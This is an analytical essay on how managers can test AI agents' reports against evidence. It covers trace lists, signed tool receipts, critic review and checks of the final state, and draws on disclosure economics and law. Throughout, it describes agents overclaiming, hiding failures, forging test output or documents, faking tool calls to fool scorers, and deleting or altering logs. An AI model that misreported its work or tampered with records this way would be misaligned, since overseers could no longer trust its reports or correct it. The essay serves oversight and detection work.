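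OpenAI's remedy doesn't settle what causes overclaiming in later models. The GPT-5.6 models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that they skipped part of a feasible one, which would be misgeneralization again. Or some graders may have kept rewarding confident reports. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on long but feasible tasks, with graders reading only the report for some copies and checking it against the full transcript for others. If overclaiming grew only when graders read just the report, reward for apparent success would be the better explanation. If overclaiming appeared after training on short tasks in which every claim had been true, that would favour misgeneralization.

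Neither explanation accounts for why the agents stop early. In Vasudevan and colleagues' study, 71% of incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished, and only 21% reached the limit on actions.

Some false reports may also be ordinary mistakes. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof, as though it had recalled the familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it did. An agent that planned to run the tests but didn't might therefore report that it had run them.

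But mistakes can't explain everything. In Guo and colleagues' tests, one agent's log showed "Dose found: None" just before the agent gave a specific dose. The share of answers that hid a failure also fell from 77.5% to 30% when the researchers told GLM-4.5 not to guess and to report any problems. It fell from 87.5% to 52.5% when they dropped the requirement to answer in a fixed format, which may leave no obvious place to admit a failure. The wording of the manager's request can therefore change how likely the report is to be false, and a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

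## When the agent controls the evidence

In the examples so far, the harness or some other program wrote the record, and the agent had no influence over it. Agents often have more control. When the agent writes its report on the billing repair, it chooses whether to attach the test output. It can also write its own file and call it "test_results.txt". Because it runs commands on the company's machines, it may be able to delete or edit the log that would have shown whether it ran the tests. These possibilities affect the capture probability d and the stray probability f in different ways, so the manager has to treat them separately.

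### Proof the agent could have attached

Suppose the agent reports that all 212 tests passed but attaches no output, although attaching it would have taken a moment. Economists have an argument for assuming the worst in such cases. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, buyers can conclude that a box with no label is empty. Sellers expect buyers to think this way, so they disclose the true number.

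Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a seller who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. The seller can always reveal everything, and will hold something back only if the buyer then thinks at least as well of the product as the full facts would justify. So the buyer's estimate is never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so they can never be too high either. The seller therefore gains nothing by hiding a fact that matters to the buyer.

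For the same argument to work against the agent, five premises have to hold:

- The agent knows whether it ran the tests.
- If it ran them, it has proof that it can show cheaply and the manager can check cheaply.
- It can hold evidence back but can't fake it.
- It wants the manager to believe the claim.
- The manager knows all this, and the agent expects the manager to draw the obvious conclusion from missing proof.

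If all five premises hold, an agent that ran the tests always attaches the output, so missing output proves that the claim is false. If a premise holds only most of the time, some honest agents will attach nothing, and the manager has to estimate d again.

Some claims are easier to prove than others. Grossman notes that anyone can weigh a diamond, but no third party can easily check a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. Likewise, an agent can show output for "all 212 tests passed" but has nothing comparable for "the new code is easy to maintain", so a lack of proof is little evidence against the second claim. For goods whose quality is hard to prove, Grossman turns to warranties. A seller who can't prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers can take a refusal to promise as bad news. The company that sells the agent could offer a similar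 warranty, but the agent itself has nothing to pay with.

Limited space also makes an omission weaker evidence against the agent. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose an agent has sped up ten web pages but may attach loading times for only three. If the slowest of those three takes two seconds, then on this reasoning the manager should assume that the other seven take at least two seconds, but not that they fail to load.

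### When the manager can't tell whether proof exists

Milgrom admits that the proof assumes the buyer can detect when the seller is hiding something, as if the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests dropping that assumption by making the number of facts the seller holds uncertain, but does not explore the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether managers have any information to disclose. A firm with bad news can then stay silent and pass for a firm with no news.

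Grossman's apple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and a quarter of sellers haven't counted their apples and can't prove they haven't. Sellers who know they have fewer than about 33 apples will then leave the label off, and buyers will value an unlabelled box as if it held 33. Half of the unlabelled boxes come from sellers who haven't counted, and hold 50 apples on average. The other half come from sellers who know their count is low, and hold about 17 on average. A missing label still lowers buyers' estimate from the overall average of 50, but no longer to zero. If only one seller in a hundred hadn't counted, buyers would assume about 9 apples.

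An agent may lack the evidence itself, like the seller who hasn't counted. If a subagent ran the tests and sent back only "all 212 passed", the main agent has no test output to attach. The manager, who sees only the final report, can't tell this agent from one that made the result up.

People also tend to be too trusting when someone withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback. A manager who never finds out which unsupported claims were false doesn't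 get that feedback.

### Does an agent have a reason to show its proof?

The premise about motive is the most doubtful one for an agent. Young and colleagues' model of silence shows how much depends on it. In the model, a source may be biased for or against a statement, either strongly or weakly. It also has some level of expertise and faces accuracy constraints, meaning pressure to say only what is true. A weakly biased source says what it believes. A strongly biased source whose belief goes against its bias lies if the accuracy constraints are weak and says nothing if they are strong. A source without expertise has no belief and says nothing, unless it is strongly biased and its accuracy constraints are weak.

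A silent source may be hiding an unwelcome truth or may not know the answer. Suppose the statement starts out as likely true as false, and that each of these is 80% likely: the source is strongly biased, its bias favours the statement, the accuracy constraints are strong, and the source knows the answer. Under the model's rules, silence makes the statement 68% likely to be false. If the source is only 20% likely to know the answer, the figure drops to 53%, because ignorance explains most of the silences. If the source probably knows the answer but is only 10% likely to be strongly biased, the figure is 54%.

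Young and colleagues' first experiment suggests that people reason much like this. The researchers gave 325 British participants eight short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about the effects of the government's tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of the governing party with no role in finance. The question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. Participants inferred that the truth was whatever the politician would not have wanted to say, and they inferred this more strongly when the politician was the minister and when the question came in parliament. Another 49 people estimated the politicians' biases, knowledge and constraints, and the model used these estimates to predict the participants' answers. Its predictions accounted for 98% of the variance in the eight average answers.

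The second experiment's results fitted the model less well. Its 185 participants judged whether an employee called Carl had committed some offence at work, after learning that a colleague called Keith had said nothing when asked about it. When Keith was Carl's friend, the answers followed the model. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the model predicted that his silence would suggest Carl's innocence most strongly if he worked with Carl every day and was asked at an official enquiry. Instead, participants drew the stronger conclusion when Keith rarely saw Carl at work, or when someone had asked him at a party. Young and colleagues suspect that participants thought Keith might keep quiet for another reason, such as fear of reprisals from colleagues for getting a fellow worker into trouble. They haven't yet found a version of the model that includes such a loyalty motive and reproduces the results.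 The experiments also measure only what people infer from silence, not whether those inferences are correct.

Agents can have other reasons for leaving out evidence. A company may have told its agents to keep reports under 100 words or never to paste logs into them. An agent that follows these instructions will leave out the test output whether or not it ran the tests.

The manager also can't rely on an agent to have the same motive in every session. Its training may have given it a tendency to appear successful, but Guo and colleagues' tests showed that the strength of that tendency varies with the prompt. An agent may also not know that anyone wants proof. If nobody asked it for the output, it hasn't refused to provide it, unlike the politician and Keith, who both ignored a direct question.

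The manager can remove that last doubt by asking for the test output. Suppose that without a request, 30% of agents that ran the tests attach the output, and 2% of those that didn't run them attach something that looks like it. Missing output is then 1.4 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, which raises the probability that the claim is false from, say, 20% to 26%. If a request raises the 30% to 95% and leaves the 2% unchanged, the ratio becomes 19.6, and missing output raises the probability from 20% to 83%.

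### Evidence the agent writes itself

That calculation assumed that the request wouldn't lead more agents to invent output. But an agent that writes text easily can invent a plausible block of test results with about as little effort as the sentence "all 212 tests passed". Grossman's and Milgrom's models rule out lying, but agents do write false claims, as the overclaims that Smyth and colleagues counted show.

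Forgery raises the stray probability f. The table shows the effect when d stays at 0.95 and the claim starts out 20% likely to be false.

| Stray probability (f) | Likelihood ratio of a missing trace, for falsity | Probability that the claim is false if the trace is missing | Likelihood ratio of a found trace, for truth | Probability that the claim is true if the trace is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
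| 0.02 | 19.6 | 83% | 47.5 | 99.5% |
| 0.20 | 16 | 80% | 4.75 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 71% | 1.9 | 88% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 50% | 1.2 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 80% |

Forgery weakens both results as evidence, but it weakens a found trace far more. When f rises from 0.02 to 0.50, the ratio for a missing trace falls by about half, from 19.6 to 10, while the ratio for a found trace falls from 47.5 to 1.9. Among 1,000 reports, 200 of them false, the colleague finds the trace for 760 true reports at either value of f. The colleague also finds it for 4 false reports when f is 0.02, and for 100, half of all the false reports, when f is 0.50. The search finds nothing for 40 true reports in both cases, but the number of false reports with no trace falls from 196 to 100.

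If an agent that skipped the work were more likely to leave the trace than one that did it, f would exceed d, and a missing trace would be slight evidence for the claim. A neat summary of the tests could be such a trace. An agent that ran the tests may move straight on to the next task, while one that skipped them may write a summary to make its report look complete. Such a summary doesn't meet the definition of corroboration.

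A request for proof can therefore backfire. Suppose that asking for test output raises d from 0.30 to 0.95 but also raises f from 0.02 to 0.50, because some agents that skipped the tests now make up the output. Missing output becomes stronger evidence against the claim, since its ratio rises from 1.4 to 10. But output the agent provides becomes weaker evidence for the claim, since its ratio falls from 15 to 1.9. The manager avoids this trade-off by asking for something the agent can point to but not write, such as the position of the test run in a transcript that the harness keeps.

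The value of f depends on who could have produced the trace. The agent can write anything in its report and put any file in the project folder. pytest produces its own results file, but an agent with permission to change that folder can usually edit the file afterwards. It has less opportunity to alter a log on a server it can't write to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small-scale faking of tool calls in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated, so it would be wrong to set f at zero just because the trace is in a transcript. But those agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so the manager can't use 7% as the stray probability for ordinary repairs.

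For files that an agent saves, f can be high. It would be 0.45 if the agent faked documents it couldn't download as often as Guo and colleagues' agents did. If 95% of successful downloads leave a copy on the disk, a copy is then only about 2.1 times as likely after a real download as after a failed one. The manager would do better to check the network log for the download.

An agent can leave a false trace without intending to deceive. It might start a notes file with a plan that includes "run full test suite" and later tick off every line at once, even though the tests never ran. A later session might then read the file and repeat in good faith that they did. For the manager, an honest mistake like this raises f just as a deliberate forgery does.

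Several traces from the same agent also add less evidence than they seem to. The manager may find the test result in the final report, in the notes file and in the comment the agent saved with its code changes. If these were independent, each with a ratio of 1.9, together they would favour the claim by almost 7 to 1. But an agent that has written a false result once will probably repeat it, so the combined ratio stays close to 1.9.

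### Deleted and altered records

Courts have long dealt with people who control the evidence against them. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The goldsmith didn't produce the stones at trial, and the judge told the jury that unless he did, they should presume the worst against him and value them as if they were of the finest quality. Grossman's buyers draw a similar conclusion from an unlabelled box.

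Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It rests on the presumption that a party who controls evidence would have produced it if it had helped their case. Courts may draw the inference when a party destroyed evidence, withheld it, or declined to call a known witness. American courts allow it in civil trials, but in criminal trials the Constitution protects a defendant who stays silent. English law changed in 1994 to let juries draw conclusions from some silences, and police now warn suspects that failing to mention something they later rely on in court may harm their defence.

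Modern American rules are stricter about lost computer records. Since 2015, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has allowed a court to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that information lost through carelessness might have helped the party that lost it. For the manager, the reason a log was deleted therefore matters more than the fact that it is gone.

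Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent's claim to have run the tests is false. Agents that skipped the tests delete the session's activity log 10% of the time, and agents that ran them do so 1% of the time. A deleted log then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 10, which raises the probability from 20% to 71%. If a cleanup script also deletes half of all logs at random, a missing log is only about 1.09 times as likely when the claim is false (0.55/0.505), and the probability rises only to 21%. If another record shows that the agent gave the command to delete the log, the manager can rule out the script, and the probability is again 71%.

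What the agent deleted also matters. An activity log exists whether or not the agent ran the tests, so an agent that skipped them has a reason to delete it. A folder of test output normally exists only if someone ran tests. If the transcript shows that the agent deleted such a folder at the end of the session, the deletion may even support its claim that it ran them. The manager would still want to know that the folder didn't date from an earlier session.

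Alteration is harder to deal with than deletion because the colleague may not notice it. An agent that can edit a log could remove the lines for nine failed tests and leave the lines for 203 passes. A colleague who found many passes and no failures would take this as support for the claim, although the log would look the same whether or not tests had failed. Once the manager knows that the agent edited one entry, the other entries it could have edited deserve less trust too. But files can also change for innocent reasons, such as a second test run replacing the results of the first, so a results file that is newer than the report doesn't by itself show tampering by the agent.

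Courts also use adverse inferences to discourage people from destroying evidence and to stop them from profiting when they do, so the manager can't simply take a probability from the legal rule. A judge can have good reason to hold a missing document against a party even if the document probably contained nothing important. A manager can likewise refuse to release repairs that arrive without test output, and future versions of the agent might learn to keep that output. That policy may be sensible, but it doesn't make this particular agent any more likely to have skipped the tests.

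### Iraq's missing documents

Iraq's claim to have destroyed its banned weapons shows how an adverse inference can go wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them, and that summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest. When it later admitted this, it could produce few documents to show what it had destroyed.

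Many governments didn't believe Iraq's claim that it had destroyed its banned weapons. In January 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had provided no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax. The next month he warned the Council against assuming that weapons existed because nobody could account for them. The American and British governments maintained that Iraq still had banned weapons, and invaded in March. They relied on intelligence reports as well as on the gaps in Iraq's account.

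The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq's claim had been largely true. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1991 and 1992, although the group couldn't document that the destruction was complete. The group found a few old chemical munitions but no stockpile.

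People wrongly assumed that a party telling the truth could easily prove it. They expected a state that had disposed of so many weapons to have the paperwork, and Iraq probably would have had it if it had followed the Security Council's procedure. But Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, partly to hide that it had failed to declare them, which gave it a reason not to create the records it later needed. The documents would therefore have been missing even though its claim was largely true.

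Suppose an analyst in 2002 thought Iraq's claim was 70% likely to be false before considering the documents. If truthful states could produce convincing records 95% of the time and untruthful ones 5% of the time, missing records would raise that figure to 98%. But if a truthful state that had destroyed its weapons in secret could produce such records 20% of the time, the figure would rise to only about 73%. Most of the analyst's doubt should therefore have come from other evidence, especially Iraq's record of lying. Until 1995, for instance, it had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme.

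The premise about motive was doubtful too. Iraq had a reason to prove that it had disarmed, because it wanted the UN to lift economic sanctions. But according to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have such weapons. A government with both aims might not have shown all the proof it had.

It was still reasonable to blame Iraq for the missing proof, since Iraq had broken rules that, if followed, would have produced it. An agent can put its manager in the same position. It might run all 212 tests in a temporary copy of the project, delete the copy and the test output against instructions, and report the result truthfully. The manager could fairly criticise the agent for deleting the output, but would be wrong to treat the missing output as strong evidence that the tests never ran.

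In such cases, the overseer can look for traces that the event would have left even if nobody had tried to document it. In early 2003, Iraqi workers dug up a site where Iraq said it had blown up bombs made for biological agents, and they unearthed fragments and intact bombs for UN inspectors to examine. If an agent deleted its test output, the harness's transcript might still contain the command that started pytest.

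## Writing down the expected traces in advance

An overseer who starts searching without deciding what to look for can nearly always find something missing. Suppose a real repair leaves 20 independent traces, and a search finds each one 95% of the time. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So even when the agent did everything it reported, the search misses at least one trace in about 64% of cases.

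A colleague who checks for all 20 traces and then reports "There is no results file" makes the gap sound more serious than it is. Assume each trace has a 5% chance of being missing if the claim is true and a 1% chance of being present if it is false. If the manager had named the results file beforehand, its absence would raise the probability that the claim is false from 20% to 83%. But this colleague would have reported any gap, and about 513 of 800 true reports have at least one, as do practically all of 200 false reports. A gap picked out afterwards therefore raises the probability only to 28%. Even that figure ignores the other 19 traces, and if the colleague found them all, the claim is almost certainly true.

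People who want to believe the agent can make the same mistake. If the agent did nothing, and each of the 20 traces has a 5% chance of turning up anyway, the chance of finding at least one is again 64%. People who want to believe the agent can also explain away any missing trace if they are free to think of excuses after the search.

Naming the traces before the search prevents both mistakes. *SCOUT* (2026) similarly tells a model that checks other agents' work not to hold an agent to requirements that the task never stated, or to a standard that the checker set itself.

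The manager can name several traces, but should also decide beforehand how many must be missing to count against the claim. If there are five independent traces, and each is found 95% of the time when the claim is true, 23% of true claims will be missing at least one trace, but only about 2% will be missing two or more.

### What goes on a trace list

A trace list is written before the search and names the traces that a true claim would leave. It starts with the exact claim, because a vague one can fit almost any record. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's task into small questions that someone can answer from the record. In its example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel stay that starts on 15 March. A reviewer who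 has to write down both dates will probably notice the mismatch, which a reviewer who asks only whether the agent followed the instructions might overlook.

For each claim, the list gives a trace, where it would be, and the program or person that writes it. The writer matters because the agent can forge some traces more easily than others. The list also includes the capture probability d and the stray probability f, even if they are rough guesses, so that the manager can't adjust them later to suit the result.

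The list also includes when the trace should appear. The test run should come after the agent's last edit to the code. An earlier run would show that the agent ran the tests, but not that the finished version passes them.

Finally, the list includes innocent reasons why the trace might be missing and what the manager will do if it is. The table shows a list for the billing repair. Its probabilities are illustrative, and those for the last two claims assume that the colleague has already found a test run.

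| Field | "I ran the suite" | "I ran all of it" | "Every test passed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | A command that starts pytest, with its output | 212 tests collected, none deselected | A last line with 212 passes, and exit code 0 |
| Place | Transcripts of the agent and its subagents | The output of that command | The output of that command |
| Writer | The harness | pytest, copied by the harness | pytest, copied by the harness |
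| d | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| f | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Time | After the last edit, before the report | Same run | Same run |
| Innocent reasons for absence | A script with another name started the tests; someone deleted a transcript | The harness shortened the output | The harness shortened the output |
| If missing | Look for such a script, then treat the claim as probably false | Run the suite again before release | Run the suite again before release |

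An expected trace can be missing because the output was cut off. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent printed a bibliography and its instructions together, and the result was cut off because it ran to 1,579 lines. If a harness cuts the last line of a test run, the transcript won't contain a count of passes even though pytest printed one.

Each innocent reason on the list should count only once. The d of 0.98 already allows for scripts with unusual names, so the manager can't also discount the silence because such a script might exist. But if the colleague looks for a script like that and finds none, d goes up and the silence becomes stronger evidence.

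### Claims that leave no distinctive trace

Some claims don't fit on a trace list as they stand. Suppose the agent reports, "I considered rewriting the billing module but decided against it." The transcript might contain a sentence about rewriting the module, but the agent could write that sentence without seriously weighing the option, or weigh the option without writing the sentence. That puts d and f close together, so the manager learns little from finding the sentence or from not finding it. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, so the manager may not be able to read it at all.

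The manager can ask for something more definite before the work starts. The table gives some examples.

| Vague claim | Checkable claim | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| "I considered rewriting the module." | "I built a small version of the rewrite and timed both." | Two timing commands before the final edit |
| "I reviewed the code carefully." | "I opened all 14 files that use the billing module." | Contents of each file in the tool results |
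| "I made sure nothing else broke." | "I ran the invoice and refund tests after my last edit." | Test output for both groups |

The new claims don't mean quite the same as the old ones. An agent might time both versions after it has chosen one. But the timings are still useful to the manager, who usually has no use for the agent's private deliberation.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) gives one indication of how many claims an overseer can make checkable in this way. It writes the steps of an agent's work as formal conditions. Code or external tools could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions, such as whether the agent wrote certain content to a certain file. The other 158, or 11%, needed a model's judgement, for example on whether there was enough evidence that a repair was comprehensive. These conditions were written to be checked, so the share of claims that code or tools can't check is probably higher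 in ordinary reports.

If a claim can't be restated, the manager should leave it off the list and mark it as unchecked. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes a checking program for each task, follows this rule. It first lists the evidence that will be available, then skips any requirement that evidence can't settle instead of inventing a substitute test.

### Estimating d with known events

The best way to estimate d is to create known events and count how many the search finds. The manager could start 60 test runs through the agent's usual harness and ask the colleague to look for them in the records.

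If the colleague finds all 60, the search may still miss some in general, but the manager can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of runs. A search that missed 5% of runs would find all 60 with a probability of 0.95 to the 60th power, or 4.6%, and a higher miss rate would make that result even less likely. When there are no misses, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the colleague missed one of the 60, the limit would rise to about 8%.

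Sixty perfect trials therefore support a d of at least 0.95, not the 0.98 in the table. With d at 0.95, a missing test command makes the claim 83% likely to be false, compared with 92.5% at 0.98. The manager would need about 150 trials without a miss to support 0.98, and about 300 to support 0.99. The manager can estimate f in the same way, using sessions in which nobody ran the tests.

These calculations assume that the trials resemble real work. If the manager types "pytest" 60 times on one quiet afternoon, every run will have the same obvious name and use the same machine. Real agents use scripts, subagents and remote machines, and their sessions sometimes crash, so the manager might find every trial run and still miss a third of the real ones.

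*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that compares an agent's statements with signed records of its tool calls and gives a warning when it can't find support for a claimed action. The program was right 93.2% of the time on a fixed set of 250 cases, but only 76.7% of the time on 60 replies from agents using live tools.

Nearly all of the deterioration came from more warnings on honest replies. The program still caught about 96% of unsupported replies, but the share of honest replies that drew a warning rose from 10% to 38%. If a warning is treated as a missing trace, its likelihood ratio fell from about 9.5 to 2.5. At the first ratio, a warning would raise the probability that a claim is false from 20% to 70%, but at the second it would raise it only to 39%.

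Six of the 13 false alarms in the live test came from tools with names the program didn't recognise, such as "git_commit". The other seven came from agents that had truthfully reported a failed attempt. The 38% false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only 34 honest live replies, but a manager would probably meet both causes in practice.

To avoid this problem, the manager can draw the trials from ordinary sessions. If the company's build server independently records some test runs, the colleague can look for those runs in the transcripts. The colleague shouldn't know which sessions contain one, because people search harder when they know there is something to find. The manager should also repeat the trials after the harness changes.

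### OverclaimBench's list of defects

Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues wrote something like a trace list for the defects they planted in OverclaimBench. For each defect, they recorded a description and every file and line that a reader would need to identify it. They could then check whether all of those lines had appeared in an agent's tool results.

The researchers also tested the list. A model that read only the relevant files had to report the defect, and it had to stay silent once the researchers had removed or repaired the defect. For defects spread over several files, the model also had to stay silent if any of those files was missing. If it had still reported the defect, the researchers would have been wrong to treat every file on the list as necessary for finding it.

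These checks gave the model only the relevant files, and it reported every defect. Agents doing the full reviews were less reliable, so even a well-tested list can give too high a value for d if the test is easier than the job.

The rates from the full reviews are more realistic. For the claim that an agent saw all the evidence for a planted defect, with a mention of the defect in its report as the trace, d is 0.832 and f is 0.018. A report that doesn't mention the defect is about 5.8 times as likely if the agent hadn't seen all the evidence as if it had. That would raise a 20% suspicion to 59%. A mention is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 46 in the agent's favour.

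### Receipts for tool calls

A trace list works better if the harness creates reliable traces. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NABAOS, a system that writes a receipt every time an agent uses a tool. The harness signs each receipt with a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

The receipt stores the tool's inputs and raw output as hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The table shows which fields the published signature formula uses.

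| Field | In the signature formula? |
|---|---|
| Receipt ID | Yes |
| Name of the tool | Yes |
| Hash of the inputs | Yes |
| Hash of the raw output | Yes |
| Time of the call | Yes |
| Number of results | No |
| Selected facts, such as an email's sender | No |
| Duration | No |

Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but according to the formula it wouldn't. A checker could still catch the change by counting the results in the raw output, if the harness kept a copy.

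The system works in six stages:

1. The user makes a request, such as "Check my email for messages from Alice".
2. The harness runs the search and signs a receipt.
3. The harness gives the model the request, the search results and the receipt's ID.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim with its source and a receipt ID.
5. A separate program verifies the signatures and compares the claims with the receipts.
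6. The user sees the answer with a rating of how well the receipts support it.

The comparison depends on the type of claim. If the claim is that Alice sent three emails, the receipt must show three results. If the claim is an inference that Alice is worried, the program checks only that the emails behind the inference exist. If the claim is that the model found nothing, the receipt must show a search with zero results, which provides a trace for a claim that is otherwise hard to corroborate.

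Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages, of which 600 were correct and 1,200 contained one of six kinds of planted error. NABAOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did worst on invented sources, catching 78.4%. It gave a false alarm in 4% of the correct scenarios. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average only 87%.

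Basu made the errors by editing correct answers, for example by changing three emails to five. Real errors may be subtler, and Maxwell's results suggest that performance could fall considerably on live work. Even so, it is a useful warning that answers based only on the model's general knowledge, with no receipt, were correct 71.2% of the time. Those answers used no tool, so nobody should have expected a receipt.

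A valid receipt shows that the harness recorded a particular call and reply, but not that the reply was true. If a faulty booking service returns "confirmed" without making a reservation, the receipt will be genuine even though no flight was booked. A receipt also doesn't show that the agent reasoned correctly from the reply or summarised it fairly. The harness can't write receipts for actions that bypass it, so Maxwell's program, which signs receipts outside the agent's own process, has a complete record only if the agent has no other route, such as direct access to the command line.

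*Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four model providers it examined had begun signing some of this material themselves. Anthropic signs blocks of its models' reasoning, and Google's signatures for Gemini 3 also cover tool calls. A provider can use these signatures to detect changes when the material is sent back to it, but outsiders can't use them to verify where the material came from.

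In Basu's system, the company that runs the agent holds the signing key, so it could sign a false receipt. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service that receives the agent's call should sign the receipt instead and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. For example, an airline would sign the receipt for a booking. This makes forgery much harder, because neither the agent nor its operator has the airline's key.

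The public log can still lack a receipt for innocent reasons. Figuera notes that the log will be empty whether an agent did nothing or acted without calling any participating service. Even when receipts exist, the log's operator may fail to return them, the index may not cover them, or the owner may search the wrong log. By Figuera's own account, no services had adopted the scheme in May 2026, so the capture probability for such a receipt was zero.

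### From a claim back to its evidence

Once the traces exist, a reviewer still has to find the relevant ones. A long session can contain hundreds of tool calls, and a test run partway through may or may not support the final report. Kim and colleagues' LEDGER system represents the session as a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links.

The lowest layer consists of the original records. Above it, a model groups related records, such as a command and its output, and combines the groups into phases of work, such as inspection or validation. The links show, for example, that a command used a file or produced a table, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from "all tests passed", follow the links back to a test run, and open the original output.

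In one of Kim and colleagues' two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. The researchers listed the steps they expected to see: inspecting the existing code, placing and writing the function, adding tests, updating the documentation and running the tests. The agent checked how the library handles missing nodes only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and ran a new test. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which run had checked which behaviour. If the manager's question were about the safeguard, the first run would not be evidence, because it took place before the agent added the safeguard.

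A missing link is much weaker evidence than a missing record, because a program copies the original records but a model decides how to group and connect them. Kim and colleagues warn that the model can get this wrong, but they give no figures for how often it does. A reviewer who finds no link between a claim and a test run should therefore search the original records before concluding that there was no test.

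### Starting from the agent's claims

A second model can also turn the agent's claims into a checklist and test each one. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with other ways of checking work by seven coding models. The second model, or critic, could run commands in the agent's workspace but wasn't allowed to change the work. It sent its findings to the agent so that the agent could make repairs.

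In claim-guided review, the critic lists the task's requirements, then examines each change. It also adds an item to the list each time the agent says something is tested, works or is done. It does all this before running any checks. In task-first review, the critic builds its list from the task alone. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench and on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

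| Material given to the critic | Review | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes only | Task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes and transcript | Claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Changes and transcript | Task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Every version helped, and cost 1.00 to 1.25 times as much as working without a critic. But claim-guided review did better than task-first review in only one of the four comparisons, so the results don't show that starting from the agent's claims repairs more faults. The study used about 30 tasks from each collection, so the differences may be due to chance.

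But the study measured whether the finished work was right, not whether the agent's report was true. If an agent fixes the billing fault but invents a test run, the task is solved, and a task-first critic has no reason to look for the run. A manager who wants to know whether to trust the agent's other statements needs the list to include the agent's claims.

One of the study's cases shows why running new checks matters. An agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines containing an internet address. Working without a critic, it finished with "39 passed, 0 failed" on its own tests, but its pattern failed the benchmark's test. The 39 passes showed that the agent had tested the pattern, but they weren't good evidence that it worked. In another run, a task-first critic tried a line with the date before the address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent then fixed it.

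### Checking the final state

When an agent claims a result, the manager can often check the result itself instead of the history. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of it. If the airline stores every refund in that database, the missing entry is nearly decisive evidence against the agent's claim.

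Checking for a single entry can miss other mistakes. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) replays the correct actions on a copy of the database, then compares that copy with the whole database after a session. This would also reveal a refund to the wrong customer or an unwanted cancellation. Outside a benchmark, the manager rarely has a complete correct copy, but can still write down the entries that should and shouldn't change.

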